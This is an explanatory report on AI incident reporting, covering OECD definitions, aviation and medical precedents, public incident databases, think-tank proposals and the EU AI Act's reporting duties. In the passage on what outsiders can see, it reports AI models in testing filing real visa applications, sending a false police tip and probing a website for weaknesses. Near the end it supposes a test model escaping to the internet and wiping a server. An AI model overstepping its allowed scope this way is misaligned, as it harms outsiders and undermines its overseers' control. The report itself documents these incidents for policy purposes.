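# AI incident reporting: from think-tank proposals to the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

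## What AI incident reporting is for

AI incident reporting means recording cases in which artificial intelligence systems cause harm, or nearly do, and passing the record to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, another company, a researcher or the public. Industries in which mistakes can kill people, such as aviation and medicine, have run reporting systems for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. Since 2020, volunteers and international bodies have collected AI incidents in public databases. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now require the companies behind the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority.

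### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The nearest thing to an international vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that sets policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote its definitions after a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An *AI incident*, for the OECD, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

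- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These categories of harm are broader than they look. Health includes mental health, property includes money, and harms to rights include disinformation and hate speech. Deliberate misuse counts as an incident, and training a model on copyrighted material can count even before anyone uses the model. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with an everyday case in which a swindler used AI to impersonate Brad Pitt and took a woman's money. That is an incident even if the AI did not malfunction.

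A *hazard* is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives the adult dose whenever a parent asks about a child's cough syrup. The flaw is a hazard from the day the chatbot goes live, even if no parent has asked yet. If a parent asks and the pharmacist catches the mistake before the child swallows anything, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If nobody catches it and the child falls ill, it is an incident. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards because no harm has occurred.

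Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents. American aviation law calls the harmful event an "accident" and uses "incident" for less serious events. A rule that companies must report "incidents" would therefore cover near misses under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's.

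The OECD also defines a more severe category, the serious AI incident, which covers events such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda aligned this definition with the draft of the EU's AI Act, but left each country to decide how severe an incident must be to count as serious.

### Learning and accountability

People set up reporting systems to learn why something failed, so that it does not fail again elsewhere, or to hold someone accountable for the failure, by ordering repairs or imposing a fine. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical error, found that these purposes are compatible in principle but hard to serve together in practice. Wei and Heim found 25 years later that systems with both goals are still rare.

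Candid reports are hard to get. A nurse who has given a patient the wrong drug knows better than anyone how it happened, but she is also the person the report can hurt. A 2025 review of the research, *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, found that these nurses overwhelmingly fear reporting. They worry about their reputations, their income and the courts. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found that staff in English hospitals report more where they describe an open environment and fear punishment less. It found no relation between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality, and it advises against judging hospitals by the number of reports. Doing so would penalise honest hospitals. Wei and Heim note that the fear persists even in anonymous schemes, where only the reporter knows who reported.

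Learning also relies on different incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Most of the evidence therefore comes from near misses, and an analyst who has enough of them can spot a weakness before it injures anybody. Serious injuries suit compulsory reporting because, as the Institute of Medicine observed, they are easy to identify and hard to conceal. Near misses can easily go unreported, so collecting them depends far more on goodwill.

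Mandatory reporting can lead companies to hide incidents, but it may also make them more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws in which consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

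### Precedents in aviation and medicine

Aviation deals with the conflict by giving the two jobs to different institutions. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, which had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) traces the reporting system of that name (ASRS) to this crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and NASA started it in April 1976.

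Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender and destroy the original. The FAA pays for the system and promises not to use the reports for enforcement. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for someone who broke a rule by accident, has had no violation in the previous five years and filed a report within ten days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports through 2023, and more than 7,400 safety alerts that resulted from them.

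The promise does not cover accidents or crimes. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), a federal rule, requires an aircraft's operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident, and of listed events such as a fire in flight. The NTSB, an independent investigator, holds hearings to establish facts and probable causes, and does not permit questions about fault or legal liability at them. NASA collects the reports in which people admit mistakes, and the FAA, which has the power to punish, does not use those reports.

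The Institute of Medicine wanted a similar division for American hospitals. States would require reports of deaths and serious harm and publish the results, while near misses would go to separately run voluntary programmes under legal protection. The existing compulsory state programmes gave it cause for concern. Colorado's received 17 reports in its first two years, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. Few states had the money or expertise to look for trends in the reports they collected.

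England has gone further than most in copying air accident investigators. Since October 2023, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has investigated failures in patient care without assigning blame or liability. The law bars disclosure of its evidence, with limited exceptions. The government's *HSSIB safe space fact sheet* compares this "safe space" to the rules for air and marine accidents. The Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) describes a bill that would abolish HSSIB and move its work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that penalises hospitals, behind an "internal wall". According to Patient Safety Learning, MPs objected in June 2026 that a body that enforces the rules has a conflict of interest when it also investigates.

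It is doubtful that any of this carries over to AI. Wei and Heim cite an American railway scheme, modelled on ASRS and also administered by NASA, which only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. A trusted administrator is evidently not enough if the industry does not want to take part, and AI companies have reasons not to, since they compete fiercely and guard the details of their models and training data. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with trade unions, which hardly exist in AI. Aircraft incidents fall within a single industry, whereas a general AI model can do harm in a bank, a school or a hospital, each with its own regulator.

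### What outsiders can see

A public database and a legal duty to report are different instruments, though people often discuss them together. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers its cases from reputable news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and has people review them. Both collections are open to the public, and nobody is required to contribute. Because they hold what journalists or bystanders happened to notice, they are useful for seeing what kinds of harm occur but much less useful for finding out why. Wei and Heim judge that they often lack the information needed for safety learning.

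Unlike a database, a legal duty requires a particular company to report specified events to a specified authority by a deadline, and the authority may penalise the company if it doesn't. The public may never see these reports, whereas a database can inform everyone.

The argument for mandatory reporting is largely that AI companies have information that governments lack. The company that runs a model can keep logs of what the model did, and it tests the model before release, when no outsider is present. It is also likely to hear from unhappy customers before any official does. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

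Two episodes from 2026 show how wide the gap can be. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts both. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a model fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website, and across May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. In July another test ended with a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The officials had the applications and the tip in their hands, but the records that tied them to an AI test were Anthropic's. A database built from news reports could have listed neither until the company spoke. (The department processed none of the applications, so on the OECD's definitions they look like a near miss.)

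Developers do not see everything either. Anthropic noticed the police tip only in late September, about two months after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. Businesses that build products on a model, their customers or independent testers may be the first to notice much of what goes wrong with it, so Wei and Heim favour channels for several kinds of reporter. Companies also face the nurse's problem. A frank report, as Hoefer points out, records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and that information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

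### The laws, the think tanks and their terms

Both laws regulate companies according to the models they make. A model is the trained core of an AI product, and its *developer* is the company that trains it. The EU instead uses the term *provider*, which is roughly the company that puts a model or a finished system on the market under its own name. For the best-known models, the provider and developer are usually the same company. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. *Frontier model* is a looser term for the most capable models at a given time. California's law defines it by the amount of computing used in training.

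The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a broad law that sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents, and it places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is much narrower. It covers frontier models and the catastrophes they might contribute to, and requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. China has also required generative AI services to report illegal content to the government since 2023.

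Two think tanks did much of the early work on what a compulsory system should look like. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington. Its researchers proposed a "hybrid" system, which *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) summarises as a combination of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in London, studies extreme risks, including those from AI and biotechnology. In 2024 it urged the British government to set up its own incident reporting system so that ministers would not have to rely on newspapers to learn of AI failures.

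## The first incident databases and calls to share failures, 2020 to 2023

AI companies have good reason to publicise their systems' strengths and keep quiet about their weaknesses. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) warned that this gives regulators, users and the public a skewed picture of the risks. Fifty-nine people from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks contributed to the report, which looked for ways developers could back up their claims to be careful. One of its ten recommendations was that developers share more information about AI incidents, including behaviour that could cause harm but had not yet. Outsiders who know how similar systems have failed can ask a company harder questions.

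A company that discloses a failure bears the bad publicity alone, while its competitors also learn from the failure. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral third party, bound by a non-disclosure agreement, collect private details from each company and remove anything that identified the company. Researchers would then search the collection for patterns. NASA already ran a similar system for American pilots. The scheme would be voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues conceded that it could not show whether a company had disclosed everything. They added that experience with sharing might inform "any eventual government efforts to require or incentivize" reporting.

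The first large database, which opened to the public that November, was easier to build because it collected failures that were already public and did not need companies to disclose their own.

### How the AI Incident Database works

The AI Incident Database started at the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by its corporate and non-profit members. The machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor founded the database to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. Several people already kept lists of AI failures in online documents, but finding those relevant to a particular product meant going through the links one by one. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) imagined the manager of a social network searching the database for "translate" before launching a translation feature. The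 search would return an incident in which police arrested a man after his "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them".

McGregor borrowed from aviation accident databases and from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software security flaws that then had 141,076 entries. CVE gives each flaw a permanent number so that people at different companies can be sure they mean the same flaw. The AI Incident Database numbers incidents the same way.

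A research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled most of the first entries. He took links from two of the existing lists, used them to choose search terms, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of Google's results. At its launch in November 2020, the database held more than 1,000 reports, such as newspaper articles, describing fewer than 100 incidents. Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. People disagreed about how far the technology or the humans were to blame, and keeping the reports together preserved that disagreement. It also made the incident easier to find, because a search could match words in any of the reports.

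A submission now goes through roughly the following steps, according to Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*:

1. Anyone can submit a public document through a form on the website. It may be a news story, a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure.
2. An editor decides whether the document describes an incident. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. The AI must also have mattered, in the sense that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Finally, at least one source must support the essentials. A document that describes only a danger goes in as an "issue", which is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard.
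3. The editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. Suppose a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later opens an investigation. Both documents belong under one number. A separate event usually gets its own number, but if the same system has caused similar harm for similar reasons, the editor may record it as a "variant" of the earlier incident.
4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, adding "allegedly" or "reportedly" where nobody has established the facts. The entry also names who built the system, who used it, who suffered harm and which product was involved.

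An entry records what the sources allege. The editors do not investigate, and according to the guide, an entry is not a finding of legal liability or technical cause.

Matching new reports to existing incidents takes time, and McGregor foresaw in 2020 that it would need better tools. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposed software that suggests which incidents a new report might belong to, so editors have less to search through.

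The database supplies the numbers and the documents and leaves the analysis to other groups, which can add their own classifications to the entries. McGregor designed it this way because the Partnership's members agreed on so little. They had once discussed endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not do so because they disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people.

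CSET's classification separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which an observer usually cannot see directly. Another classification, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault may have caused the harm. Classifying incidents is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that each scheme had been applied to fewer than a third of them. CSET's annotators had repeatedly refined their definitions but still sometimes classified the same incident differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify incidents, and a pilot study that compares eight models with expert reviewers.

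The database has grown quickly. It had just over 400 incidents in December 2022 (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022) and 874 in January 2025, when *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) drew on all of them. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1,828, though the true count is somewhat lower because editors retire duplicates' numbers. It is less clear whether product managers consult the database before a launch, as McGregor hoped. The early requests to collaborate that he lists came from accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and academics.

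### CSET asks the government to collect accidents

CSET took the idea to American policymakers in July 2021 with *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021). Helen Toner had contributed to the 2020 report on trustworthy AI, and Zachary Arnold had helped write the database's first criteria for an incident. They drew scenarios from the database. In one hypothetical, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake whenever they detect a human face. Bruce Springsteen's face then appears on the side of city buses to advertise a concert tour, and taxis across the country stop short, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario was based on a real case in which a Chinese camera system shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on a passing bus.

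The taxis show a failure of what Arnold and Toner call *robustness*, in which unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In a failure of *specification*, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted, and in a failure of *assurance*, people cannot adequately monitor or control it. Arnold and Toner thought AI might cause more accidents than earlier technologies, partly because so many machines can run the same model. If every car in a fleet uses one image-recognition program, a flaw in it could make any of them crash. They also expected competition to give companies a reason to release systems before they were ready, so they thought pressure from customers was unlikely to be enough to prevent accidents.

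The brief asked the federal government to consider a repository for reports of AI accidents and near misses. It cited as models the National Transportation Safety Board's database and the centres through which companies and government share intelligence about cyberattacks. To persuade companies to contribute, the government could protect their commercial secrets, draw up common standards for reports, "or even mandate disclosure of certain types of incidents". The brief mentioned mandatory disclosure only there and in an endnote, which said Congress was considering a similar rule for cyberattacks. It did not specify which accidents a company should have to disclose, or to whom.

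Paeth and colleagues observe that the word "accident" nominally excludes intentional harm, so a system for reporting accidents could leave out a scam in which someone impersonated Brad Pitt. "Incident" covers both accidental and intentional harm, and is now the usual term.

### Other collections

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works much like the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both as free collections of hundreds of cases, taken mainly from news and trade media, to which the public can submit incidents for editors to review. As its name suggests, AIAAIC also covers controversies, algorithms and automation.

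The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) follows CVE more closely and records weaknesses in AI systems, so it can list a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor replaces most of the editors with software. It takes news articles from a commercial feed, groups those that cover the same event, and labels the event an incident or a hazard, with an AI-written explanation. In September 2026 it classed an article about the potential use of AI for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The AI Incident Database would not have given such an article an incident number, because the article describes no specific event.

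Both databases draw largely on the world's news, but their different methods produce very different totals. The OECD monitor had about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026, and by early December the OECD put the figure at about 19,600. It had added more entries in under three months than the AI Incident Database had in six years.

None of these collections provides the confidential channel that Brundage and colleagues had wanted. The closest is a later site run by MITRE, the non-profit behind CVE. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, companies can use it to confidentially report attacks on AI systems, including voice cloning and model tampering. An attack is easier to admit to because the company is the victim.

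### What the press does not see

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents". If a bank discovers that its lending model has been turning down the wrong people and quietly replaces it, the failure may never reach journalists or the database's editors. The editors also normally exclude errors that a company catches in testing, because they harm nobody outside it.

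Near misses are even scarcer. The OECD's definition of an incident excludes them. The database accepts them, but only when something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. If a robot starts to swing its arm wildly, the event qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The rule makes sense for a record of harm, since a safeguard that works is hardly a failure. But an engineer might also want to know how often the safeguard was needed, and newspapers are unlikely to report that.

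Incident reports often lack a technical cause even when the harm is well known. On 9 November 2026 an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The city's notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, lists the cause as unknown. Another recent entry concerns AI agents that tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, while a testing firm was evaluating them. Epoch published its own account but did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of car crashes often lack the technical detail needed to tell one failure from another. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme deals with this by marking each cause as known or potential, though the potential causes are still guesses.

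A legal duty to report would not fill all of these gaps. As Paeth and colleagues point out, a customer may have altered the system or connected it to other systems, and the logs may be incomplete or lost. It can also be impossible to show that the harm would not have happened without the AI.

### Why the counts are not rates

The rising numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming, partly because incidents vary widely in how much harm they involve. The Toyooka bus case, in which nobody was injured, counts as one incident. So does the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, the authorities took many children into foster care, and the government resigned. The editors could not say exactly when that incident began or ended, and they could just as reasonably have counted each family's case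 as a separate incident.

Press coverage also changes over time. Suppose that robotaxis have 200 minor collisions in a city in each of two years. The local papers report 4 of them in the first year and 20 in the second, after an editor assigns a journalist to follow the robotaxis. A database built from press reports would show a fivefold rise in collisions, even though the true number had stayed the same. If the taxis also drove twice as many miles in the second year, the number of collisions per mile would have fallen by half. A researcher needs the true number of collisions and the number of miles to calculate a rate, and press reports don't provide either.

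The number of new entries can also rise because editors catch up on old cases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024 that entered the database as incidents 1456 to 1459 in the spring of 2026. On a chart of new entries, they would look like a rise in Croatian incidents in 2026. The pace of editing matters too. Atherton reports that the database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026 and, in a later roundup, 148 between May and July. That 37% rise could reflect more harm, more journalism or more editing time. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, against 93 for the next named contributor, so if he took a long break, the number of new entries would probably fall even if harm did not.

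The OECD offers a partial correction by showing incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, even though incidents seem to attract more attention. But the number of news stories is a poor proxy for how much AI is used, and the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

Comparisons between companies or countries are just as risky. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent spectacular events, prominent companies, rich countries and stories in English, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations or in the ordinary business of government. They warn researchers not to present the counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure, and not to treat a lack of entries as evidence that nothing went wrong. The database can establish that a particular kind of failure has happened at least once, which is enough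 for the manager with the translation feature.

### The 2023 argument for going beyond volunteers

By 2023 CSET's researchers had spent some time classifying these records and found them messy, incomplete and slow to analyse. In *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer published that year, Frase and Dixon compared the spread of AI to a worldwide experiment that nobody was observing properly. Tests before release cannot reproduce everything that happens afterwards, so people learn much of what they know about a system once it can already do harm. They wanted a planned study of those harms, with clear goals, agreed definitions, secure funding and somebody responsible for each part of the work.

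They also wanted different rules for different events. A death might require a quick report with the basic facts, followed by an analysis of the cause. Incidents involving the police might all be reportable, however small, while a robot vacuum cleaner getting stuck on the stairs would not need to be reported. The public could see summaries and trends, while regulators and auditors saw the detailed causes, since some reports would contain personal information or reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use.

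Their warning about rigid rules comes from banking. An American law of 1970 requires banks to report any transaction of more than $10,000 on a highly structured form, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later amendment introduced the Suspicious Activity Report, which has room for free text. Banks may also file one about anything they find suspicious. These reports are harder to analyse, but much better at catching new kinds of crime. An AI reporting form with only tick-boxes would presumably miss new kinds of failure.

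Frase and Dixon divided reporting into three types. *Citizen* reporting, by journalists, academics and other watchdogs, fills the AI Incident Database. It is quick to set up and good at catching unexpected harms, but it rarely explains the cause, and it tends to peak when a subject is new and then decline. In *voluntary* reporting, the people and organisations involved choose whether to report, usually with guidance on what to include, so companies can leave out whatever embarrasses them. *Mandatory* reporting is more consistent and can require an analysis of the cause, but it burdens small organisations, needs enforcement, and produces worthless reports if the criteria are too broad. It is also slow to start because a law or policy must be adopted first.

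They concluded that AI would "likely need" a hybrid of all three. The watchdogs would keep finding what the rules had not anticipated, and the law would require companies to disclose what they preferred to keep private. This was a more definite case for mandatory reporting than Brundage and colleagues or Arnold and Toner had made. No country had yet tried such a system for AI in general, so the case rested on a comparison of advantages and drawbacks. It did not settle which incidents a company would have to report. CSET left a fuller comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting to a later paper.

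## The reporting duty written into the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

When Arnold and Toner suggested in July 2021 that the American government might require companies to disclose certain AI accidents, the EU already had a draft law that would require this. The European Commission had proposed *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) that April. Article 62 of the proposal gave companies at most 15 days to report a serious incident, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need an outside inspection before sale, such as lifts. Others have a sensitive use listed in the proposal, such as hiring, lending or policing.

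### A duty borrowed from product law

The proposal treated AI much as EU law treats products such as lifts. The manufacturer checks the product, attaches a CE mark to show it meets the rules, and monitors it for faults once customers have it. National inspectors, called *market surveillance authorities*, can order a recall. Article 63 of the proposal applied the EU's existing market surveillance regulation to AI and specified that "product" in that regulation would include AI systems.

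The reporting duty closely resembles one in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. Under that law, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The Commission used almost the same wording for AI and added serious damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure. Providers also had to report malfunctions that breached EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

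This origin helps explain who receives the reports. Manufacturers report dangerous goods to the authority that can order a recall, because inspectors need to get those goods off the shelves. Article 62 sent reports directly to the enforcer and offered no immunity for reporting, unlike NASA's scheme for pilots.

The words "might have led or might lead" in the 2021 proposal would also have covered near misses and some hazards. If an AI system at a waterworks had ordered ten times the safe dose of chlorine and an engineer had canceled the order in time, the company that supplied the system would have had to report it.

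### What changed by 2024

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, a guide to EU documents. Parliament formally approved the text in March 2024, and the Council in May. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

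In the final text the near misses are gone. A serious incident, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
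- serious harm to property or the environment

The company that supplied the waterworks would now have nothing to report, because nobody drank the water.

The thresholds are also uneven. A disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers fix the same day may not count. The fundamental rights category does not contain the word "serious", so on its wording alone, a hiring system that unlawfully rejects one woman because of her sex has caused a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an analysis from 2024, doubted that authorities across the EU would assess the threshold uniformly.

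The negotiators also had to deal with general-purpose models, for which the proposal had no rules. The proposal classified systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six days before the Council agreed its position, has no single purpose, and OpenAI may not know whether a customer is using its model to write poems or to rank job applicants. After much argument, the negotiators gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with a reporting duty in Article 55. The reporting duty for high-risk systems became Article 73.

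### Reporting on high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a sufficient link between the system and the harm, and in any case within a fixed number of days after becoming aware of the incident.

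| Event | When the provider must report immediately | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | In all cases | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | Once the provider or deployer establishes or suspects that the system caused it | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | Once the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after awareness |

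A *widespread infringement* is roughly a breach of EU law that harms or is likely to harm people's collective interests in several member states. One possible example is a lender's scoring system that unlawfully turned down the same kind of customer in Spain, France and Poland.

The three deadlines are the same as in the Medical Devices Regulation, which allows 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. They run from the day someone learns of the incident, so a report can still be on time even if the harm went unnoticed for a year. A provider still investigating at the deadline can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

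The Act is less clear about whose knowledge counts. Suppose a fire service uses AI to rank emergency calls, and the system gives a house fire a low priority and someone dies. The fire service, which is the *deployer* because it uses the system, suspects the cause on 1 March. It must immediately inform the software company, which is the provider, but the message arrives only on 8 March. The ten-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but Article 73 does not explain when the deployer's knowledge is "applicable". The report is due by 11 March if the fire service's knowledge counts, and otherwise by 18 March.

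After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that these can include a recall or a ban on sales. The authority must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action.

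Some providers have a lighter duty. Makers of medical devices already report deaths and injuries under medical device law, so Article 73 requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of systems on the list of sensitive uses if another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on them.

### Reporting on the most capable models

A single clause sets the reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(c), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires them to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate"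 to national authorities.

This duty applies only to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that level.

The clause is less specific than Article 73. It sets no deadline in days and does not specify when the period for judging "undue" delay begins, which could be when the harm occurs, when the provider hears of it, or when the provider works out that its model was involved. It also does not specify what information is relevant or when it is appropriate to tell a national authority as well. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the duty on models, so it does not resolve these questions.

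Under the Act, a code of practice was meant to supply such details, and the 2025 Code does contain deadlines. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

Article 55 also applies the Act's confidentiality rules to information that authorities obtain under it, including trade secrets. That may make companies franker with the AI Office, but other developers and the public then depend on what the Commission or the company chooses to disclose.

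### A definition written for systems

The drafters gave model providers a duty to report serious incidents but kept a definition of "serious incident" that refers to incidents "of an AI system". Under the Act, ChatGPT is an AI system, but the GPT model inside it is not. A provider that supplies only the model might argue from a literal reading of the definition that it never has a serious incident to report.

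That argument would probably fail, because it would leave the clause with almost no purpose. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, applies the duty where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The sensible reading is that the model causes an incident that happens to a system. A model also has to run inside software to do anything, and once it can browse websites or operate a computer, the model and software together fit the Act's definition of a system fairly well.

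It is harder to decide when the model is the cause. Imagine that a brewery connects a general-purpose model to its boiler and disables the pressure cut-off to save time. The model raises the pressure too far and the boiler explodes. The definition covers harm that a system "indirectly" leads to, but the recital requires the model to have *caused* the incident, and here the brewery's recklessness was also a major cause. Recitals guide judges in interpreting a law but do not create duties, so it is uncertain how far the stricter word narrows the definition. If the brewery's system is not high-risk, Article 73 does not apply and the model's provider is the only company with a duty to report under the Act. Article 55 does not require the brewery to tell the provider what happened.

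The definition of a serious incident also fits some dangers of powerful models badly. Article 55 requires providers to protect their models against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. But a theft becomes a serious incident only when one of the four harms follows, unless the loss of the files is itself serious harm to property. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so a provider must assess what its model might do, but it has to report only what has already happened.

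### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) had no counterpart in the 2021 proposal. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it exempts research, testing or development of an AI system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

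The exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 25*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Without it, a university group training a small model for an experiment would have to work out whether it was a regulated provider. But the exemption also covers companies developing products, which may be testing far more capable models. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes pre-release research models twice, because its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves them out.

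The exception for real-world testing covers the temporary testing of an AI *system* "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A trial of a hiring tool on real applicants fits this definition well, but not every test that harms an outsider does. If a developer tests an unreleased model in a simulated company network, and the model gets onto the internet and wipes a stranger's server, the developer could say that it never meant to test anything in the real world and that the exemption still holds. A regulator could reply that the test took place in real-world conditions, whether or not anyone had planned it. Incidents of this kind turned the question into a practical dispute in 2026.

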